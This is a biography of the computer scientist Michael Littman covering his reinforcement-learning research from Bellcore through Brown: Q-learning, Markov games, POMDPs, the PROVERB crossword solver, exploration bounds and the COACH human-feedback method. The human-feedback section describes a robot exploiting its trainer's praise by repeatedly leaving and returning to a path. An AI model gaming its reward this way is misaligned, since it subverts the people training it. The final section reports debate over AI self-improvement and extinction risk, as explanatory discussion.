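# Michael Littman: a professional biography

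## Yale, Bellcore and the Brown doctorate, to 1996

Michael Littman (born 1966) is an American computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn which actions to take from rewards and penalties, which often come after a delay. He is a University Professor of Computer Science at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, and since July 2025 he has also been Brown's first associate provost for artificial intelligence. He did much of the research that established his reputation before he turned thirty, first at a telephone-industry laboratory and then as a doctoral student at Brown.

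### A tic-tac-toe program

Littman entered Yale in 1984 and left in 1988 with a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science, according to the vita in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* (1996). His master's thesis was on massively parallel computers. Neural networks were coming back into fashion at the time, and researchers mostly trained them by supervised learning, showing the network an input together with the correct output. Littman told Ella Scallan, in *From teaching machines to teaching people* (2026), that he was more interested in how to make such systems behave. So, as a hobby, he wrote a program for his home computer that learned to play tic-tac-toe, a project that shaped his career.

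Although the game is tiny, it is hard to tell which moves deserve credit for a win, because the player makes several moves before finding out whether it has won.

After Yale, Littman took a job at Bellcore, the research company jointly owned by the American regional telephone companies. There he described his program to David Ackley, who had studied under the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Ackley told him that the subject was called reinforcement learning and that Richard Sutton had just published a paper on it, and proposed inviting Sutton to give a talk. That is how Littman heard of Q-learning, now one of the field's basic methods, probably before anyone had published a paper on it.

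Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) write in *Reinforcement Learning* that, unlike in supervised learning, the learner is told its immediate reward and new state after each action, but not which action would have been best in the long run. They call the tic-tac-toe difficulty "temporal credit assignment" and rank it as the biggest problem a reinforcement learner faces.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability T(s, a, s′) that the action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In tic-tac-toe against an opponent with fixed habits, the state is the current board, and the order of the earlier moves doesn't matter. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in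 each state, that maximizes the expected total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps away worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step the learner corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

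Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The term max_a′ Q(s′, a′), the learner's estimate of the best it can do from the new state, solves the credit problem. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. After the first win, the value of the winning move rises to 0.5. The next time the learner plays through the same positions, the value of the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although that move has never been rewarded directly. Over many games, the value spreads back to the opening moves.

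The learner doesn't need to know the probabilities T, because it learns from the transitions it experiences. Its estimates converge to the true values if it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α slowly enough. These conditions are hard to meet in any environment much larger than tic-tac-toe.

### Bellcore, 1988–1992

Littman spent four years in Thomas Landauer's Cognitive Science Research Group at Bellcore, where Ackley was his direct mentor. The two worked on artificial life, computer simulations in which populations of simple creatures live, breed and die. They were interested in how evolution and learning interact. Each creature inherited a fixed network that scored situations as good or bad, and a second network that learned during the creature's life to choose actions that raised the score.

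The work bears on the question of where rewards come from, which the MDP leaves open. An engineer can specify rewards for a robot, but nobody does this for an animal. Littman observed in his thesis that the only true reward signal in biology is death, which an animal perceives too late to learn from. In simulation, however, creatures evolved their own reward functions over many generations, and these were useful guides to which situations were good or bad. He warned against taking the biological analogy too literally.

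Littman and Landauer developed a way to search for French documents with an English query, without using a dictionary or translating the query or documents. Their method starts with a collection of documents available in both languages. The system combines each document with its translation into a single text, then builds a table of how often each word occurs in each combined text. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, compresses this table into a space with far fewer dimensions. Words that appear in the same texts end up close together in that space, so "dog" lands near "chien". The system can then place a new document in either language according to its words, and a query retrieves the nearest documents. The method only works for language pairs that have translated texts to start from. Landauer and Littman received US patent 5,301,109 for the work in April 1994.

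Littman began graduate school in 1992 under a Bellcore programme that supported employees through a doctorate. He spent a year at Carnegie Mellon University, then transferred to Brown to work under Leslie Pack Kaelbling, who became his adviser.

### Games in which a player must be unpredictable

The first of his well-known Brown papers grew out of "sumo", a video game that Ackley had designed. Littman wanted a program to learn to play it. He recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he realised Q-learning could not produce a good strategy, because a good player has to fake out the opponent, which takes some randomness.

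Matching pennies is a simple example of the problem. Two players each show a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the first player always shows heads, the second can show tails and win every round. Any other fixed pattern that the opponent can work out fails in the same way. If she instead shows heads at random with probability p, her average score is 2p − 1 against an opponent who shows heads and 1 − 2p against one who shows tails. One of these is negative unless p is one half, where both are zero, so she is only safe if she chooses by tossing the coin. Q-learning picks the single action with the highest value, so it cannot arrive at this strategy.

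Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), proposed a wider model. A Markov game is an MDP with two or more agents, whose joint actions determine the next state and the rewards. The paper treats the case of two agents with exactly opposed interests, and it defines the value of a state as what the agent can guarantee against the worst possible opponent:

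V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The agent chooses π, a set of probabilities over its own actions a. The opponent then chooses the reply o that hurts the agent most. Q(s, a, o) is the immediate reward for that pair of actions in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. Littman's learning method, minimax-Q, replaces the simple maximum in Q-learning with the expected value of the best π against the opponent's most damaging reply. To find that π, it solves a small linear program (an optimisation problem in which every constraint is a straight-line inequality) at every step, which makes it slow.

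He tested it on a toy version of soccer. Two players stand on a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. On each turn, both choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the computer carries out their moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball if he has it, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go. An attacker facing a well-placed defender can be sure of getting past only by choosing randomly between moves.

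Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. One policy in each pair trained against a random opponent, and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. He then froze all four and tested each against a random player, a player with hand-written rules, and a "challenger" that used Q-learning to find that policy's weaknesses. The figures are the share of completed games that each policy won.

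| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The first test did not distinguish the four players. On the second, one of the Q-learners looked like the best, but Littman found that it had by luck learned a defence that was perfect against the hand-written rules. Neither Q-learner won a single game against a challenger trained against it, because every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence.

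The minimax policies did far better, though not as well as the theory predicts. They should break even against any opponent in a fair game, but they did not, presumably because a million steps of training was too few. The paper calls the better of the two "beatable but only barely so", although it lost five games in eight.

The retrospective acknowledges other gaps in the paper. The experiments were small, and Littman could not yet prove that minimax-Q converges on the right values; he proved this later with Csaba Szepesvári. He also learned that game theorists had been studying the same model as "stochastic games" since 1953, before anyone had invented MDPs. Critics asked why the players should stop learning before the test, since a player who keeps adapting may not need to randomise. Littman granted that separating learning from testing was awkward, but defended the aim of producing a finished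 policy that is hard to exploit.

The paper's largest gap is that it covers only agents with opposed interests. Most dealings between agents mix conflict with cooperation, and Littman had expected to have something to say about those by the next conference deadline. Several papers later, he doubted that the general case could be meaningfully solved. The framework itself lasted, giving researchers a common way to pose problems with several learners. The International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) gave the paper its Influential Paper Award in 2015.

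### Acting without knowing the state

In an MDP, the agent always knows what state it is in, but a robot in an office building often does not, because corridors look alike. It may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, without knowing which. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent gets only imperfect clues to its state and must act on probabilities. Operations researchers had studied POMDPs since the 1960s. Littman worked on them with Kaelbling and Anthony Cassandra, a fellow student whom he called his closest collaborator on the thesis.

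Their central account is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which they first submitted in 1995. The agent carries a belief b, a probability for each possible state. When it takes action a and observes o, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to state s′, before the observation is considered. The factor O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o in state s′, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The belief holds everything in the agent's past that is relevant to its next choice, so the problem becomes an MDP again, with beliefs in place of states.

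The paper's example is an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door brings a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. At the start it gives each side a 50% chance of hiding the tiger, so opening either door has an average reward of −45. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to 85%, but opening the right-hand door still has an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens again and hears the same thing, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and the average reward for opening that door becomes about +6.7. If the second clue contradicts the first, the belief returns to 50%.

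When the game continues indefinitely, with the tiger placed anew each time the agent opens a door, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five. Listening changes nothing behind the doors and lowers the agent's immediate reward, but the agent does it without being programmed to be curious, because the information raises the reward it can expect later. POMDPs don't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, which is a large part of their appeal.

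Computing such policies is the hard part. A plan for several steps is a tree, with a first action, then another action for each possible observation, and so on. With the tiger's three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. But very few of them matter. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for some belief. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman judged the existing algorithms highly inefficient and offered a faster one.

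The 1998 paper describes the "witness" algorithm, which avoids listing all the plans. It keeps a small set of good plans and changes one branch of one plan at a time. After each change, it uses linear programming to check whether the altered plan beats every plan in the set at some belief. Such a belief is a witness that the set is incomplete, and the algorithm adds the best plan for that belief. Kaelbling and colleagues prove that the set is complete if no single-branch change improves on it at any belief.

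This moved the limit without removing it, because some problems need enormous sets of plans however one finds them. By 1998 a newer method, which Cassandra and Littman had helped to develop, was already faster in practice, and Littman called the state of the art "still quite primitive". The work's influence came more from bringing the model to AI researchers and explaining clearly how to reason in it. The 1994 paper won a AAAI Classic Paper Award in 2013, according to Brown CS's *Michael Littman Honored With 2013 AAAI Classic Paper Award* (2013). Littman says there that the three of them were drawn to the work because it fascinated them that a decision could be optimal even when the agent making it lacked some of the facts. The 1998 paper won the Classic Paper Award of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, as Polhemus (2021) reports in *Michael Littman And Collaborators Win IJCAI's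 Classic AIJ Paper Award*.

### What the thesis proved

Littman finished his doctorate in the spring of 1996. His thesis opens with the question "What should I do now?" For each model in turn, he examines how hard it is for a computer to find the best answer. Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n⁵.

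Linear programming solves ordinary Markov decision processes in polynomial time, but Littman, Dean and Kaelbling cautioned in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that this efficiency was theoretical and that large problems still needed better practical methods.

Planning becomes harder when the agent is uncertain about its state. Littman proved that it is NP-complete even in a world without chance, when the agent cannot tell which state it started in and has a limited number of steps. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them, and such a method for one would give a method for all. Checking a proposed plan is easy here, because one can run it from each possible starting state, but finding a plan may mean searching through a vast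 number of candidates.

Adding chance and noisy observations moves the problem into a class that theorists believe is even harder. Littman showed that if the agent also plans without a time limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the general problem, even if someone finds a fast method for NP-complete problems. Markov games are difficult for a different reason. Their exact solutions can involve irrational numbers even when every reward and probability is a simple fraction, so a program can generally only approximate them more and more closely.

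These results concern the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier. Still, they gave researchers reason to stop looking for an efficient algorithm that works in every case. Littman advised designing uncertainty out of an application where possible, and otherwise working on special cases and approximations.

### The survey

In May 1996, the month of his degree, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey that Littman had written with Kaelbling and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon. Results in reinforcement learning were then scattered across psychology, statistics, control engineering and operations research, and Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook was two years away. The survey put the main methods into one notation, included short programs that a reader could implement, and assumed only some familiarity with machine learning, so it became a standard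 introduction to the subject.

Many algorithms came with a proof that they would eventually behave optimally. Kaelbling and colleagues called this guarantee "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", since a learner that quickly reaches 99% of the best performance may be preferable to one that takes ages to reach perfection. They thought a better measure was regret, the reward a learner loses because it had to learn instead of acting optimally from the start.

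Regret depends on how the learner balances exploration, which means trying uncertain actions to learn about them, with exploitation, which means repeating actions it knows to be rewarding. The survey illustrated this with a gambler who has a fixed number of pulls on a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The more pulls the gambler has left, the more worthwhile it is to test a machine that has so far looked second-best. For problems with many states and delayed rewards, the survey reported that there was no good, formally justified way to strike this balance and that practitioners relied on rules of thumb.

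## Duke, AT&T Labs and Rutgers, 1996–2012

After his doctorate, Littman was an assistant professor at Duke University in North Carolina from 1996 to 1999, then worked at AT&T Labs in Florham Park, New Jersey, from 2000 to 2002. Brown CS's *Michael Littman Returns to Brown with Professor Appointment* (2012) gives his title at AT&T as member of technical staff in the AI Principles Research Department. From 2002 to 2012 he taught at Rutgers University, also in New Jersey, and he chaired its computer science department for the last three of those years. He worked mostly on other topics at Duke and AT&T, but at Rutgers he returned to the question his 1996 survey had left open, how a learner should divide its time between exploring and exploiting.

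### A crossword solver

PROVERB, the first computer system to solve a broad range of American-style crosswords, grew out of a Duke class project in the fall of 1998. Its name is short for "probabilistic cruciverbalist" (a cruciverbalist is someone who does crosswords). According to American Scientist's *Going Cruciverbalistic*, it started from an archive of words that Greg Keim, a graduate student, had stored to help him with puzzles. Keim, his fellow student Noam Shazeer, Littman and several others developed the archive into PROVERB.

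*PROVERB*, the crossword solver described by Keim, Shazeer and colleagues (1999), first generates possible answers to each clue and then searches for a combination that fits the grid. Thirty modules produce weighted lists of candidate answers without using the grid. For the three-letter clue "Farrow of 'Peyton Place'", the movie module gave MIA a weight of 0.91 and the first names of other cast members about 0.01 each. Other modules search thesauri, an encyclopedia or lists of place names, and two use the same matrix technique as Littman and Landauer's French–English search at Bellcore. Each module also gives its list a confidence score. A merging step rescales these scores, using settings that the team tuned on 70 training puzzles, and combines the lists into one for each clue.

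The most useful source was old crosswords. The team had collected 5,142 of them, equal to about fourteen years of daily puzzles. About half the clues in a new puzzle had already appeared in this collection, and so had 91% of the answers. One module looked for exact matches. Another learned rules for rewriting clues, such as dropping "for one", so it could reduce "May, for one" to "May" and find the answer MONTH. Removing any single module changed accuracy on the training puzzles by no more than one percentage point, but removing every module that drew on the collection cut it from 94.8% of words to 27.1%.

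Old clues were not enough by themselves, though. On *New York Times* puzzles, the top candidate for a clue was right only 41% of the time, and the grid-filling step raised this to 89%. Shazeer, Littman and Keim (1999), in *Solving Crossword Puzzles as Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction*, explain how. They wanted the grid with the highest expected number of correct words, because tournaments award points for each word. This can differ from the grid most likely to be entirely correct, as in their example of a tiny puzzle with six words and four possible solutions:

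| Solution | Probability that it is the right one | Expected number of correct words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 35.0% | 2.37 |
| B | 25.0% | 2.83 |
| C | 26.7% | 3.23 |
| D | 13.3% | 2.87 |

A is the most likely solution, but B, C and D all contain TAD, GO and DO where A has FUN, TO and NO. Each of those shared words therefore has a 65% chance of being right, and choosing C instead of A gets almost one more word right on average.

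A real puzzle has far too many possible solutions to list, so PROVERB adjusts the probability of each candidate word according to how well its letters agree with the likely letters of the words that cross it, and repeats this many times. The resulting probabilities are not guaranteed to be correct, because crossing words form loops and the same evidence can be counted more than once. But on 600 small artificial puzzles, the method came within 1% of the best possible score on average.

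Keim and his co-authors tested the finished system on 370 daily puzzles from seven sources. It got 95.3% of words right and solved 46.2% of the puzzles without errors. On *New York Times* puzzles, it got 95.5% from Monday to Wednesday but 85.0% from Thursday to Sunday, when the puzzles are harder for people too.

Puzzles from the 1998 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament were harder still. PROVERB filled in 80% of the words correctly and would have placed 213th of 251. A version with extra modules for long, multiword answers would have placed 190th if it had finished every puzzle in under a minute.

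Before the next year's event, Will Shortz sent Littman advance copies of the puzzles, and he posted the program's answers after each round. Shortz (1999), in *Proverb, the Crossword-Solving Computer Program*, reports a score of 8,395 points, enough for 147th place out of 255. This score also assumes that the program took less than a minute per puzzle, but it took seven to ten minutes on 15 computers. On that assumption, the program moved from the bottom quarter of the field to a little below the middle.

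PROVERB did so despite getting only three of 78 words right on the fourth puzzle, whose author had turned the clues into spoonerisms. "Woe is me!", for example, had become "Moe is wee!" (answer: ALAS). After someone restored the original clues by hand, PROVERB solved the puzzle perfectly. A person who spots the trick in one clue can apply it to the others, but PROVERB had no way of doing this.

### Planning under uncertainty

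At Duke, Littman also extended his thesis work on how hard it is to compute a plan. Planning programs usually describe the world by a set of yes-or-no facts instead of listing its states, and twenty such facts give more than a million states. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) proved that for problems described this way, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal with a given probability is EXPTIME-complete. No polynomial-time method can solve such problems in general, even if NP-complete problems turn out to have fast solutions.

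Some of those plans would be too long to write down, so he next considered only plans of reasonable size. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, which he wrote with Goldsmith and Mundhenk, uses the example of building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The plan "dig, dig, build" has a 75% chance of producing a moat, so it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 44%. With more facts and steps, the number of outcomes to add up can grow exponentially, so even checking one proposed plan is hard, whereas a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that finding a short plan combines the difficulty of checking a plan with the difficulty of searching through the candidates. This puts the problem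 in a class called NP^PP, which theorists believe is considerably harder than NP.

### Replacing hidden states with predictions

At AT&T Labs, Littman worked with Richard Sutton, whose research he had first heard of at Bellcore. They and Satinder Singh, then at Syntek Capital in New York, looked for an alternative to the POMDP, which requires someone to specify the hidden states of the world and how they change. Learning this from experience is difficult because the agent never observes the hidden states.

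In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed that an agent describe its situation by predictions about things it can observe. They called a sequence of actions and observations, such as "push the door and see it open", a test. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation if the agent can use their predictions to work out the prediction for every other test, without knowing anything else about its past.

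Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one position left or right at random, or leaves it where it is if the move would take it past an end. "Reset" moves it to the far right. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2.

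An agent that remembers only its last ten steps cannot predict this exactly, because it loses count after ten floats. A POMDP can, by keeping a probability for each of the five positions. An agent can also do it by keeping only two predictions, the chance of a 1 if it resets now and the chance of a 1 if it floats once and then resets. It can tell from those two numbers how far along the sequence it is.

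Updating just two predictions takes a complicated formula, so the paper concentrates on the linear case, in which the prediction for any test t after any history h is a fixed weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen tests:

P(t | h) = w₁ P(t₁ | h) + w₂ P(t₂ | h) + … + w_k P(t_k | h)

The weights depend on t but not on h. Littman and his co-authors proved that a linear representation with at most n tests can model any environment that a POMDP with n states can.

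The proof starts with a list, for each test, of its probability of success from each of the n hidden states. At most n of these lists can be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If we choose as many tests with independent lists as possible, the list for any other test must be a weighted sum of theirs. The weights in that sum also work for the predictions, because the prediction for a test is the average of its list, weighted by the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. In the five-position example, this procedure gives five tests, so it saves nothing over the POMDP.

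The theorem therefore established that predictions could replace hidden states without making the model larger. The authors hoped that predictions would also be easier to learn, since an agent can carry out a test and see what happens, but they left this to future work. The paper dealt only with predicting a system, not with choosing actions to earn rewards. Learning turned out to be a problem for predictive models too. In *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) wrote that existing work had concentrated on learning exact models, which could not scale to complex systems, and began to develop a theory of approximate ones.

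### Efficient exploration

At Rutgers, Littman directed the Laboratory for Real-Life Reinforcement Learning. By 2002, other researchers had begun to fill the gap noted in the 1996 survey by publishing two exploration algorithms, E³ and R-max, with proofs that they learn in polynomial time. Littman, Alexander Strehl, Lihong Li and others developed new algorithms with such guarantees, including some that worked better in practice.

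They relied on optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle of treating an action as if it were as good as the evidence reasonably allows. Suppose an agent has tried one action 100 times, for an average reward of 0.6, and another only 4 times, for an average of 0.5. An agent that just picks the higher average may never find out about the second action, even if it is better. An optimistic agent could add a bonus of 1/√n to each average, where n is the number of tries. The first action then scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the agent tries the second. If that action keeps averaging 0.5, its score drops below 0.7 once the agent has tried it 26 times, and the agent goes back to the first.

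Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this to problems with many states and delayed rewards. The agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience, and then solves

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a)

Here R̂ and T̂ are the agent's estimates, n(s, a) is the number of times it has tried action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. An action it has never tried gets the highest possible value. Because the bonus is part of the equation for long-run value, it spreads back to earlier states as a reward does. For example, the agent will walk through several familiar rooms to reach a door it has rarely opened.

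An agent that acts on an optimistic estimate either does well because the estimate is correct or gains experience that corrects an estimate that was too high. These corrections can happen only a limited number of times before the estimates are accurate.

The formal guarantee is called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy falls short of the best possible long-run value by more than ε on only a limited number of steps. That number grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee doesn't limit how badly the agent does on those steps or when they occur. No guarantee could confine them all to an early period, because the agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its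 world and will have to learn about it then.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, brought the best results together. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the number of poor steps for R-max is

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

The S² appears because R-max has to estimate the probability of moving from each state to every other. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced an alternative, Delayed Q-learning, which doesn't estimate these probabilities and has the bound

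SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

The 2009 paper also proved that no algorithm can do better than linear growth in S in the worst case. *Model-based reinforcement learning* later showed that a slightly modified R-max can achieve this rate too.

For 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula for the R-max bound gives 40 trillion steps and the one for Delayed Q-learning gives 400 trillion. Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only above 1,000 states. Strehl and his co-authors acknowledged that worst-case figures could be far too pessimistic for practical problems.

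The bounds are also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. Strehl and Littman reported that their methods earned much more reward in practice than Delayed Q-learning. Their proof also required the agent to ignore experience of an action beyond a fixed number of tries, but in experiments the agent did better with a very high limit or none. Rao and Whiteson wrote that R-max performs poorly because it explores each state at random at first, and that the Rutgers interval-estimation method needs careful tuning.

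The main limit of the basic results is that the agent keeps separate counts for every state, and nothing it learns in one state helps it in another. A robot with ten sensors that each have ten possible readings has ten billion states, and it may never encounter the same one twice. Its bonuses would hardly shrink, so it would keep exploring indefinitely.

Littman's group therefore also studied problems with more structure, where an agent can apply what it learns in one state to many others. For example, if a few variables describe each state and each depends on only a few others, the agent may need exponentially less experience. But someone usually has to specify what kind of structure the agent should look for.

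### Department chair and honours

Littman chaired the Rutgers computer science department from 2009 until June 2012 and continued to direct his laboratory, according to VideoLectures' *Michael Littman*. In 2009 he was also programme co-chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. By the end of his term he sat on the executive council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and was an action editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

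Littman won best-paper awards for his work on crosswords, on the complexity of planning and on efficient reinforcement learning. AAAI elected him a fellow in 2010 for contributions to "reinforcement learning, decision making under uncertainty, and statistical language applications". He won Duke's Robert B. Cox teaching award in 1999 and Rutgers' Warren I. Susman Award in 2011. Brown CS's *Brown Alumni Magazine Interviews Michael Littman About His New Role* (2025) describes the Susman Award as Rutgers' highest honour for teaching by tenured faculty.

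## Return to Brown, the dispute over AI risk and the AI100 report, 2012–2022

According to *Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025), Brown passed Littman over five times before hiring him as a professor of computer science in 2012. He and the psychologist Bertram Malle direct Brown's Humanity-Centered Robotics Initiative, which studies what society needs from robots and the ethical, legal and economic questions they raise.

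The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named Littman a fellow in 2018 for "contributions to the design and analysis of sequential decision-making algorithms ..." (Polhemus, 2019, *Michael Littman Has Been Named An ACM Fellow*), and held the ceremony the following June. In 2022 he won the John McCarthy Award, which Brown CS's *Michael Littman Wins The IJCAI John McCarthy Award* describes as the top research honour in AI for mid-career scientists.

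Littman also teaches programming to people who don't intend to make a career of it. In his book *Code to Joy* (2023), he argues that everyone should learn a little programming so that they can tell machines what to do. Some of his research at Brown had a similar aim, letting people train a robot without programming it.

### Learning from a human trainer

The simplest way to let a person train a robot is to treat praise as a reward and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. But the robot can then learn to exploit the trainer. If it earns praise for returning to a path and loses little by leaving it, it can do best by leaving and returning repeatedly. Earlier researchers had therefore treated feedback as a comment on the latest action, and assumed it didn't depend on how the learner usually behaved.

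*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which Littman co-wrote with MacGlashan, Ho and others, tested that assumption. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green cells, rating each step from −50 to 50. For the first two rounds the dog was either "bad" (it walked through the green), "alright" (it took a detour) or "good" (it took the best route). In the third round every dog took the detour. The first step of that detour got an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

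The authors proposed that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then following the learner's current policy π, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage is then +6 for a dog that always crosses the green and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. This fits the change of sign in the experiment, though not all the data. A dog that already takes the detour should get 0 for it, but those dogs got the lowest average rating.

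Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback f to adjust the numbers θ that determine the policy:

Δθ = α f ∇_θ π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The term ∇_θ π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α is the learning rate. Praise moves θ in that direction and criticism moves it the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the trainer rating some actions more often because the learner is more likely to take them. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy should improve until no small change makes it better.

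MacGlashan and his co-authors tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of −1, +1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller. Because people react slowly, COACH applied the feedback to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that, going much further back for a +4.

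The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. For one, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it a reward of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict the trainer's ratings, learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that combined several skills. Praise could even make TAMER unlearn an action. After many quick rewards for staying still, one weaker reward lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove off.

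This was more a demonstration than a measurement, because the trainer was one of the authors and the team had designed the image features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to raw pixels in the video game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues, again including Littman, found that COACH could behave sub-optimally even when the feedback was the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

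### Forecasts from the Rutgers years

Littman had begun to speak publicly about AI risk before he returned to Brown. Alexander Kruel interviewed him for a series that started in 2011, according to *Interview series on risks from AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The interview lists Littman's Rutgers homepage, so it probably dates from 2011 or the first half of 2012.

Kruel asked Littman for the years by which he would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Littman answered 2050, 2062 and 2112. He put the chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", a mathematical term for a number close to zero. He gave the same answer for the chance that a human-level AI would modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within five years, but gave 1% for superhuman intelligence in that time if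 the AI had a very fast internet connection.

His reason was that intelligence comes from experimenting with the world and seeing what works, which introspection cannot replace. He also thought the public was oversensitive to the risk. After every robot demonstration, someone asked him whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. He thought people needed more technical understanding to evaluate risks, not more awareness of them.

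Some readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that besides introspection, a human-level AI would have a blueprint of its own design, more memory and computing power than a person, and direct access to its code. This is a good objection where experiments can run on a computer, because many copies of a program can test new learning algorithms at once, whereas a new drug has to be tried on patients. Littman's argument is a reason to expect delays in medicine or manufacturing, but it is much weaker for software that improves software.

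Another reader thought Littman pictured AI as too much like a person. The reader argued that a machine with great skill at physics and engineering might be dangerous even if it lacked conversation and the rest of human psychology, just as chess had turned out not to need general intelligence. This argument shows only that such a machine is conceivable, but that is enough to make "epsilon" look overconfident.

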